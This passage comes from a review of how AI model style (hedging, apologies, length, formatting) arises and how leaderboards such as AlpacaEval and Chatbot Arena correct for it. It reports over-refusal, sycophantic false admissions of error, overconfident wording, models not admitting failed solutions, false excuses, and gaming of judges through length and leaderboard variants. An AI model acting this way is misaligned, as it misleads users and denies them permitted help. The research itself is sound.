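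| Too doubtful about five right answers | 66% | 98% |

Misplaced doubt did more harm at first, but people recovered once the wording became reliable, whereas the effect of misplaced confidence lasted. Misplaced confidence even made people more willing to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. Each version of the experiment had only 25 participants, and real questions rarely come with immediate feedback, so the difference in recovery matters more than the exact figures.

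How much doubt is worth mentioning depends on the cost of a mistake. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) formalises this with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the probability of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p). Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means:

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The paper suggests λ = 1 for homework help, which means the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. For medical diagnosis it suggests λ = 100, which means the model should be more than 99% sure. With λ = 0, guessing carries no penalty, so the model should always answer.

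A weakener such as "probably" is more flexible than "I don't know" because the reader still gets an answer. If the assistant makes clear that an answer has an 80% chance of being right, a student may use it in a practice quiz, while a nurse may check it before giving a drug. The assistant doesn't need to guess how serious a mistake would be for each of them, provided that its wording conveys the actual chance. Attaching "probably" to every answer would help neither of them, because it wouldn't show which answers are more likely to be right.

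Softer wording can also have a social use. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who had asked an online forum whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. All the replies said they were. A language model rewrote each reply to be more receptive, for example by acknowledging the other person's perspective, emphasising agreement and hedging some claims. The rewrites kept the verdict and were almost the same length.

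In a preregistered experiment, 200 people compared the originals with the rewrites. They rated the rewritten human replies 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.13 points for replies written by language models, perhaps because the originals were less harsh. People also thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to the rewritten replies. The rewrites did more than add hedges, so the experiment can't show how much the hedges helped. It does suggest people who dislike "maybe" in an answer about a capital city could welcome "I think" in criticism of their behaviour. Preference data from personal advice might therefore encourage some hedging while data from factual questions discourages it.

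### Testing whether a hedge is warranted

Checking whether a model hedges appropriately takes many questions with known answers. Researchers group the model's answers by the confidence they express, then calculate the share that are right in each group. A single answer isn't enough, because a well-calibrated model that is 60% sure should express doubt, even though it will be right 60% of the time.

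If answers with "perhaps" are right as often as plain ones, the word is an empty hedge. If they are right less often, the word carries information, though it may still express too much or too little doubt. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports this kind of comparison for the parts of answers that rested on a model's own knowledge:

| Wording | Qwen: share of answers | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: share of answers | Llama: accuracy |
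|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 24% | 79.9% | 42% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 5% | 41.7% | 20% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 4% | 28.3% | 10% | 30.0% |
| No such wording | 67% | 58.7% | 29% | 61.1% |

Both models' hedges were informative, since their answers were less accurate when they expressed more doubt. The main problem was missing hedges. Qwen did not hedge in two-thirds of its answers, and about four in ten of those were wrong. A reader who treats plain statements as confident ones, as Zhou and colleagues' participants did, would trust many of these answers too much.

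Tests should cover a model's wording as well as its internal probabilities. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) describes a model that assigns 70% confidence to 50 answers and gets 35 right, so its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated. If it words all 50 as "The answer is X", the reader can't tell that three in ten are likely to be wrong. DeVilling blames RLHF for such unqualified assertions, but the essay is a philosophical argument and adds no new measurements of training.

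*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found a weaker link between wording and accuracy. The models it tested hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the wording scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, mainly because three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. The study shows that the models expressed too little useful doubt, but it can't show which stage of training removed it because it compared finished models.

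Accuracy is less helpful for judging caveats about risk or context, because a warning that would change what a sensible reader does may be worthwhile even when the answer is right. Such caveats were clearly missing in *Wrong with Confidence* when questions left out information needed to identify their subject. The models attempted 471 answers to these questions anyway and got 52.0% of them wrong, but mentioned the missing information or stated their assumptions in only 27 answers.

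## Why do assistants apologise so often?

There is less evidence on apologies than on length or hedging. Demonstrations alone can teach a model to apologise, and some assistants admit to mistakes they haven't made. But none of the studies below counts a model's apologies before and after preference tuning, so they can't show how much of the apologising comes from raters' choices.

### Four uses of "sorry"

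An assistant's reply may contain "I'm sorry" in at least four situations:

- The assistant refuses a request: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
- The user has corrected it: "I'm sorry, the museum closes at five, not six."
- It lacks an ability or some information: "I'm sorry, I can't open links."
- The user has had bad news: "I'm so sorry to hear about your dog."

A program that counts "sorry" would treat all of these uses alike. It would also count the word when a character in a story says it, and it would miss "I apologise for the error". The assistant admits a mistake only in the reply to a correction, and someone has to check the earlier answer to see whether it was wrong.

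Real replies can be hard to classify, even for a person. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) gives the example of a user who opened a conversation by telling Microsoft Copilot that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot replied "I'm really sorry to hear that", which people say about somebody else's bad luck, and then offered to help put things right.

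### Learning to apologise from demonstrations

The simplest explanation is that models copy apologies from the examples in their fine-tuning data. In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) used such examples deliberately, because chatbots of the time often argued or changed the subject when someone objected to an offensive remark. They had some crowdworkers write objections to such remarks and others write polite replies that accepted the criticism. They then fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot on 6,305 of the resulting dialogues, mixed equally with ordinary chat.

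| Replies containing "sorry" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| To objections | 15.5% | 98.4% |
| In ordinary chat | 4.70% | 6.09% |

Ung and colleagues warn that this count mixes apology with sympathy. Human readers classed 19.2% of the replies to objections as apologies before fine-tuning and about 90% after. In spot checks of ordinary chat, most uses of "sorry" expressed sympathy both before and after fine-tuning. The model had therefore mostly learned to apologise when someone objected to what it had written.

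A flaw in the data could undo this. Another version included short descriptions of the speakers in the ordinary chats but not in the objection dialogues, so the model could take a missing description as a cue to apologise. "Sorry" then appeared in 25% of its replies in ordinary conversation, and only 40% of those replies suited the context.

Even in the better version, five replies made up 85% of the model's answers to objections. All five contained "I'm sorry, I", which appeared in only 2% of the replies that people had written. The method of generating text probably contributed, since Ung and colleagues note that other methods would give more variety. The model also misjudged some objections. When a user said that denying women the vote had been sexist, the model apologised as if the user had accused it of sexism.

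These models are long obsolete, but the experiment used no preference data, which shows that a model can become very apologetic without it. Developers still fine-tune on demonstrations, and other assistants now write many of those demonstrations, so a new model could also learn to apologise from them.

### Refusals and stock phrases

Refusal apologies could spread in the same way if the demonstrations of safe behaviour begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't". A model that refuses too many harmless requests, like the Hausa model described earlier, would then also apologise too often. Fewer unnecessary refusals would mean fewer apologies, even if the remaining refusals still began the same way.

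Whether a stock phrase survives later training may depend on how clear its cue is. Feng, Goodman and colleagues tested this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) with the phrase "Thanks for the question." They put it in a small model's fine-tuning examples, then trained the model by reinforcement learning with a reward only for solving arithmetic puzzles. When nothing in the prompt indicated when to use the phrase, the trained model used it between 0 and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The model followed the rule perfectly in 19 of 20 runs when a marker in the prompt determined the phrase's use.

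If apologies behave similarly, an apology that always opens a refusal should be stable, while one with no clear cue could become more or less common by chance. A model's frequent apologies would then not prove that any rater had wanted them.

Feng and colleagues mainly studied the opposite problem, a model that doesn't admit failure. Across 20 runs of the same training procedure, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of its failures that it acknowledged ranged from 26% to 90%. The reward depended only on the solution, so nothing encouraged the model to admit when its solution was wrong. A developer who trains away apologies should therefore check that the model still admits its real mistakes.

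### Apologising for a right answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the classic test of whether assistants admit to mistakes they haven't made, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked an assistant a question and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, but when challenged it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

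A word count can't reliably detect a false admission, so researchers have a language model read the conversation. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) used Qwen-72B-Chat to decide whether the assistant had admitted a mistake, and the researchers checked 100 of its judgements by hand.

False admissions of error matter because a user who doubts a correct answer can't easily tell when the assistant is wrong to retract it, as *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) points out. The harm is greater if the assistant also changes its answer, which it doesn't always do.

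Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured the two separately. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, received the same challenge as in Sharma and colleagues' test, and wrote a reply of up to 1,024 tokens before choosing again. Lee read both choices from the probabilities that the model gave to the four letters, and recorded whether the reply opened with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize". These are the results for three of the models on a general knowledge test:

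| | OLMo-2 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers: conceded but kept the answer | 80.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right answers: changed to a wrong one | 19.7% | 13.6% | 12.6% |
| Wrong answers: changed to the right one | 33.7% | 43.2% | 43.1% |

When OLMo-2 was right and kept its answer, it still conceded in a large majority of cases. Counting its apologies would therefore greatly overstate how often it changed its answer. The Qwen models never conceded while keeping a right answer, but they still abandoned about one in eight right answers.

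The last row shows why developers shouldn't simply train a model never to give way. Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of questions, abandons a share *k* of its right answers under challenge, and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. The challenge then changes its accuracy by:

(1 − a) · c − a · k

Qwen3-4B was right 66.0% of the time at first, so the formula gives 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. OLMo-2 gained 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B's replies to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and the gain disappeared. So some concessions are warranted, particularly when the model has enough tokens to work through the question again. Lee used only one wording of the challenge and tested no model above eight billion parameters.

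In other tests, the share of answers that changed varied with the model and the challenge. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that, among answers clearly within each model's knowledge, pushback without an argument changed 10.7% for a Mistral model and 38.6% for a Llama model. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" alone changed 4–11% of answers, while an explicit false claim from the user changed 15–34%. Both studies counted changed answers, not apologies.

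### Do raters reward deference?

Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models often prefer well-written answers that agree with the user over correct ones. Raters who wrongly believe an answer is mistaken may prefer a reply that apologises to one that defends the answer. Training would then magnify that preference, as it does the preference for longer answers. Researchers have often repeated this explanation for sycophancy without testing whether earlier stages of training might account for the behaviour instead.

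*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models, using a saved copy from each training stage. In the part of the study closest to false admissions, the models answered mathematical and medical questions and then faced up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals. The table shows how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

| | Base model | After fine-tuning on demonstrations | After preference tuning | Final model |
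|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The base models yielded to rebuttals most often. Preference tuning made two of the models less likely to yield and one slightly more likely, so it is unlikely to be the main reason these models yield.

The results differed when users stated an opinion instead of disputing a fact. Tülu 3's rate of agreement rose from 84.8% to 92.0% at the preference stage, though the other two models changed little. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* also found that a larger OLMo model became most agreeable at this stage. Preference data may therefore encourage models to agree with opinions more than it encourages them to back down on facts.

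Yang and colleagues did not count apologies either. A base model can change its answer without apologising, and OLMo-2 often apologised but kept its answer. Preference tuning could have taught these models apologetic wording even where it made them less likely to change their answers. To find out, researchers would have to count concessions at each stage of training, separately for right and wrong answers.

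Training assistants to be friendly may also make them more deferential. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained for warmth had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the original models when users expressed false beliefs. The difference was 12.1 points when users also expressed emotions.

### Apologies in 777,000 conversations

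*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) is the largest study of apologies in real use. It covers 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, recorded between April and August 2023. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people test and compare chatbots, and many of these people were trying to provoke the models.

The researchers found apologies by searching the assistants' replies for four kinds of wording:

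- "I'm sorry", with or without a word such as "so" or "really"
- "I apologise", in either spelling
- "my apologies" or "my bad"
- "I was wrong", "I was mistaken" or "I was incorrect"

This search catches expressions of sympathy and refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" along with admissions of error. As published, it also misses "I am sorry" written out in full.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified 60 of the matching replies, labelling 53 as genuine apologies. Of these, 30 (56.6%) refused the request or gave no answer, and the other 23 included a substantive answer.

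The 56.6% is a rough figure, with a 95% interval of 43% to 69%. It doesn't describe the whole collection, because all 60 replies came from the first 1.9% of the conversations and more than half came from one small open model, Vicuna-13B. The judge also had only the reply, without the conversation around it, so there was no way to check whether the assistant had made a mistake. An appropriate refusal of a harmful request would count as deflection if it began with "I'm sorry".

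Zeng and colleagues also studied how users responded to apologies. Of the 721,020 assistant replies in their sample that were followed by another message from the user, about 8% contained an apology. They checked the users' next messages against a list of hostile phrases and found matches in 3.16% of those that followed an apology and 1.66% of those that followed a reply without one.

An apology was associated with 1.56 times the odds of a hostile message, after adjusting for refusals, the length of the reply and its place in the conversation. When a separate moderation classifier measured hostility, the figure was 2.19. Accounting for users who had already been hostile lowered these figures to 1.25 and 1.64. The association was positive in 20 of the 23 models with enough data.

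The result doesn't seem to be circular, even though the list of hostile phrases includes "stop apologising". The association became slightly stronger when Zeng and colleagues dropped the category containing that phrase and two other unreliable categories.

The pattern reverses in comparisons between models. Across 24 models, those that apologised more received less hostility after their replies (correlation −0.47). Zeng and colleagues suggest that models with more preference tuning apologise more, frustrate people less and attract calmer users. The claim about calmer users fits their data poorly, since a model's apology rate had almost no correlation with hostility in users' opening messages (0.05).

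Both patterns could arise even if apologies annoy no one. Within a conversation, an apology often comes when something has gone wrong, and a frustrated user might be hostile whatever the assistant wrote. A better model may apologise readily but give people fewer reasons to be frustrated. The association remained when the researchers excluded refusals and attempts to break the models' rules, but they had no measure of the preceding answer's quality.

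Zeng and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may teach models to offer a short apology to placate users instead of fixing the problem. Their data are compatible with this, but they didn't test it, because they observed finished models and did not vary the training. Even measuring how apologies affect users would need an experiment in which replies differ only in whether they include an apology.

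### What users make of an apology

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between apologies after three mistakes: a wrong booking time, an invented citation, and career advice based on a gender stereotype. Each apology came with the same correction, and there were three styles:

- A rote apology was just "I'm sorry".
- An explanatory apology added a cause, such as a time zone that the chatbot had not taken into account.
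- An empathic apology began "I'm so sorry" and mentioned the effect on the user, such as confusion and inconvenience.

People preferred the explanatory apology overall, then the empathic, then the rote. For the booking error, all the differences were statistically significant. For the stereotype, people preferred the empathic apology, and some thought the explanation shifted the blame to the training data. For the invented citation, no difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

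People who enjoyed chatting with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, and those who didn't were more likely to choose rote ones. Of those who chose rote apologies, 61% gave brevity as a reason.

If raters have similar tastes, a reward model would learn to score a longer apology above a bare "I'm sorry". It might also reward explanations that sound plausible but are false. In one of Magnus and colleagues' examples, a Llama model told a user that it couldn't provide links because of copyright. When the user objected, it withdrew that reason, gave another, and apologised again.

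But the study doesn't show that people want frequent apologies. Every scenario contained a real mistake and both options always included an apology, so Ashktorab and colleagues did not test a correction without an apology, or an apology for a correct answer.

### Can a chatbot apologise at all?

Magnus and colleagues, three philosophers who also worked on the user study, argue that a chatbot's apology is never genuine. They start from the philosopher Nick Smith's account, in which a person making an ideal apology accepts responsibility, expresses real regret and commits to doing better, among other things. A bank's recorded apology for a long wait has almost none of these features. But many human apologies also fall short of the ideal, so falling short doesn't by itself show that a chatbot can't apologise.

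Their stronger argument is that an apology counts only if the speaker has certain beliefs and intentions, including beliefs about themselves. Apologising is an act, like a judge passing a verdict, so it takes more than producing the right sentence. Some philosophers think language models may have states somewhat like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues doubt it, but say that even a chatbot able to make ordinary assertions might lack the first-person attitudes and social standing that an apology needs.

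The philosophers also argue that an apology repairs a relationship only if the speaker can be held to a commitment. A chatbot may keep no record of the conversation once it ends. Memory features weaken this point, which the philosophers partly acknowledge, but they reply that better answers later would not show a change of heart. Ung and colleagues' chatbot is an extreme case because it promised to reflect on users' complaints, although nothing in the system learned from them.

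One possible defence of chatbot apologies is that users can treat them as a useful pretence. Users may already treat a chatbot's factual statements this way, and can learn about the world from them even if the chatbot believes nothing. Magnus and colleagues reply that users normally learn nothing beyond the pretence when they pretend a chatbot is sorry. They know of no scholar who argues that chatbots can apologise authentically, so the disagreement is mostly about individual steps of the argument.

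They do allow that users could learn something from a chatbot's apologies if it apologised more for serious mistakes and refused to apologise when it was right. In Lee's experiment, however, OLMo-2 usually conceded even when its answer was right.

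## How do evaluations separate style from quality?

Developers often choose between versions of an assistant by having a human or machine judge compare each version's answers with another model's. If the judge favours longer answers, a version can win more comparisons by writing more. A developer who releases the version that wins most often will then tend to release a wordier one, even without training on the judge's choices.

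In AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that one sentence in the prompt could greatly change this score. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

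AlpacaEval initially did not correct for length because people showed similar biases in the data its designers analysed. This choice became harder to defend once developers were competing on a public leaderboard.

### Subtracting the effect of length

To correct for length, evaluators usually estimate how much a model's extra length helps it win, then subtract that amount in log-odds, the scale of Bradley-Terry scores.

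A hypothetical model that wins 58% of its comparisons has odds of 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38 to 1. The natural logarithm of those odds, the log-odds, is 0.32. If the model's extra length accounts for 0.25 of that 0.32, the adjusted log-odds are 0.07. That is a win rate of about 52%, so most of the model's apparent lead came with its longer answers.

The hard part is estimating the 0.25. Dubois and colleagues used a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that model m beats the baseline b on instruction x:

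P(m beats b) = σ( θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

The three terms inside the logistic function σ are for the model, the length and the instruction:

- θₘ − θ_b is the general difference in strength between the two models.
- Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so a gap of two standard deviations counts only about a quarter more than a gap of one.
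- γₓ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ terms allow difficulty to affect the two models differently. This makes the other estimates more precise.

The researchers fit the formula to the judge's recorded verdicts. They then set Δ to zero for every instruction, keep the other terms unchanged, and average the predicted probabilities. The result is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

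This made the score much less sensitive to the prompt:

| Win rate (%) | Raw: concise | Raw: ordinary | Raw: detailed | Adjusted: concise | Adjusted: ordinary | Adjusted: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Even after the adjustment for length, Claude 2.1 gained five points when the prompt asked for detail. The adjustment may not have removed all of the judge's length bias, or the added detail may have improved the answers.

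Models with short answers rose in the ranking. One older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places. The biggest drops were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length, but the evidence is circumstantial because they did not study how developers trained or chose those models.

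They also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Adjusting AlpacaEval for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The increase just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The human votes weren't adjusted, so their ranking still reflected any preference voters had for longer answers. The better match suggests that the GPT-4 judge favoured length more than people did, but it can't show that length deserves no credit.

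A developer could also exploit the correction, because the regression estimates φ separately for each model. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Almost every loss then coincided with a very short answer, so the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the raw rate. The same trick gained 40.8 points under a simpler correction, which averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers.

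### Style control on the Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, ranks models by public vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a visitor enters a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one before seeing the models' names. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked surprisingly high on ChatBotArena in the summer of 2024. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined some of its recorded comparisons with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

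The research group that ran the site explained its response in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It added four style terms to the regression:

log-odds(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The β terms are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists), and each γ is the effect of that feature on the votes. Leaving out the style terms after fitting gives a ranking by β alone.

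For each feature, LMSYS calculates the difference between two answers as (A − B)/(A + B), where A and B are the answers' values for that feature, and then normalises the result. Before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Unlike AlpacaEval, LMSYS uses the same length coefficient, γ, for all models, so a developer who truncated one model's bad answers would have little influence on γ.

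Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the win rate in an otherwise even match from 50% to about 56%.

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so this coefficient included some of the effect of length. In the same way, the coefficient for length can include the effects of anything that accompanies length and isn't in the regression.

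The corrections changed some models' ranks considerably (several models could share a rank):

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style accounted for part of the high rankings of GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, but the leading model stayed first under every version of the style control.

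### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, and Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental reached second place on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the downloadable model was a different version. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users quickly noticed that it lacked the ranked model's expressive, emoji-filled answers.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of the rules was not what it expected from developers. The Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and promised to rank the public version too.

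According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that the entry was a chat-optimised version and that it experiments with many variants. The article also notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. However, readers were not told that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. AiNews reported that when the Arena ranked the public version, it came below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

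*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that, in the published comparisons, the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. One would expect this from a model tuned to win votes. But neither company's statement describes the tuning, and the two versions may have differed in more than style, so it isn't clear how much of the high rank came from length or emoticons.

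The Arena extended its style control the same month. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a language model to label the tone of each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though this figure doesn't control for length. Adding tone and emoji to the regression lowered the experimental Llama model in the ranking and raised the more subdued Claude 3.7. Length still had the largest coefficient (0.238), while the coefficient for emoji was almost zero (−0.004). Emoji may therefore have been more a sign of a cheerful style than a reason people voted for an answer.

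### Rules and corrections since then

The Arena now has stricter rules about which model it ranks. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer who wants a score listed before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the Arena removes the score until it can retest the model.

Developers may still test several variants anonymously before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores lead to overfitting to the Arena. If a developer tests ten equally good variants and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the best score will be about 8 points too high on average, just by luck.

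The Arena addresses this by labelling a score "preliminary" until it has collected enough new votes after the public release. New votes remove the effect of luck, but not voters' preference for length. If the ten variants also differ in length, the one with the highest raw score will tend to be wordier than average, and it will keep that advantage after release.

The system prompt may matter too, as the AlpacaEval experiment showed. The April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, included a sentence that let developers choose a system prompt for a public model, but the current version does not.

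As of 2026, Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, and LMArena has released the code for the calculation.

The Arena has also changed its method for some kinds of data. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the Arena made the uncorrected ranking the default for search assistants, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary conversations that the site had turned into comparisons. These voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the same company's model had written the earlier replies, so the Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

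### When adjustment removes too much

Useful content often makes an answer longer, so a correction for length can also remove credit for that content. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of an answer that shows its working. In the invented case, if 0.15 of the 0.25 comes from useful detail, the correction should subtract only 0.10. This leaves log-odds of 0.22 and a win rate of about 55% instead of 52%. However, we can't determine from the votes alone how much of the 0.25 comes from useful detail.

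Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting experiment suggests that the overcorrection could be large. Their raters usually rejected the longer version of an answer, while Arena voters tend to choose longer answers. If the two groups have similar tastes, much of the length coefficient must come from the content that comes with longer answers. But the raters' votes on length were too unreliable for this to be more than a hint.

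The estimated effect of length could also be too low. Because the regression includes each model's general strength, it estimates this effect from how results vary when the same models meet repeatedly. Zhang, Das and Zhang found that models' wordier replies are less accurate on some tasks. If the same is true on the Arena, a longer answer may win despite being worse, and the coefficient will understate how much voters like length.

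Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on people's comparisons of answers during their own chats. The regression behind the ranking controls for length, formatting and loading time. It includes loading time because users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate the wait with more careful thought.

Some models do more work while the user waits. Scale AI found that extended reasoning helped Claude models on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, though it came third with all three controls. Part of the drop to seventh may come from penalizing the model for reasoning that improved its answers.

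One defence of adjusting for style is that the corrected ranking need not replace the raw one. The raw ranking shows which models people prefer as they are, and the adjusted ranking estimates how they would compare if their styles were the same. Publishing both, as the Arena does, lets readers see which leads depend on style. For AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues can also argue that the adjustment improves the match with human votes. The Arena can't make that argument, because its correction is applied to the human votes themselves. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of length and formatting, which would address the problem more directly.

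### The shape of the effect and the missing features

The corrections also depend on assumptions about how length affects a judge. AlpacaEval and Scale AI treat a gap of 20 tokens the same way whether the answers are short or long, while the Arena divides the gap by the answers' combined length. All three assume that extra length always shifts the result in the same direction, which was not true of Hosking and colleagues' raters once answers became repetitive.

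This matters most for models whose answers are always much longer than their rivals', because there are few comparisons at similar lengths and the adjusted score relies heavily on the formula. In Scale AI's data, an answer won only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Estimating the result at equal lengths from comparisons like these requires a very large adjustment.

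This objection can be partly answered. AlpacaEval's tanh function at least gives very large length differences less weight, and some conclusions hold under more than one correction. Grok-2 mini, for example, fell to 15th place whether LMSYS controlled for length or for formatting. But LMSYS used the same kind of formula for both, so the matching results don't test whether that kind of formula is right.

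A regression also corrects only for the features it includes. The Arena's original four don't include hedging, apology, vagueness or flattery, and they wouldn't remove Claude 3.5 Sonnet's disadvantage from refusing too often. LMSYS and Dubois and colleagues both say that researchers can add more features, and LMSYS mentions words associated with refusals as one possibility. The later terms for tone and emoji show that this works for features a program or a language model can label.

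But vagueness and unwarranted hedging are much harder to label than bold text. Each added feature also risks removing real quality, as with loading time. Correcting a judge for style doesn't make its remaining preferences reliable. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) reports that language-model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, so a model could lead after a length correction and still do poorly on those measures.

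## How is a change of style between model versions measured, and what do the records show?

Style drift is a change in how a model answers the same prompts from one version to the next. Measuring it requires sending the same prompts to both versions and comparing the answers. This takes few resources but is easy to get wrong, because hidden instructions, settings and chance can also change the answers. The style-adjusted rankings described earlier don't measure drift, because they remove the effect of style from a model's score without recording how the style has changed.

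### Setting up a fair comparison

A tester first needs to know which model is answering, and the name used to request it may not identify it. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), programmers can reach that model as "chat-latest", a name that OpenAI can assign to a different model after the next update. It is safer to use a dated version where one exists, and to record the date of every request.

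*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to chatbots twice a day and found several changes in models whose names stayed the same. On some days Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its answers changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5's answers were markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. A tester who compared two versions on one of those days could have mistaken a temporary change for a lasting difference between them.

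The system prompt also has to be the same for both versions. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review machine-learning papers through their developers' command-line programs. Replacing the program's system prompt with a single line lowered the share of papers that Claude Opus 4.6 would accept from 82% to 57%. The same replacement did not change any of Opus 5.5's ratings.

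Tests are harder to control in consumer apps, which add their own system prompts and may draw on a user's earlier chats. Testing through the API avoids both problems, but the results may not match what people see in the app.

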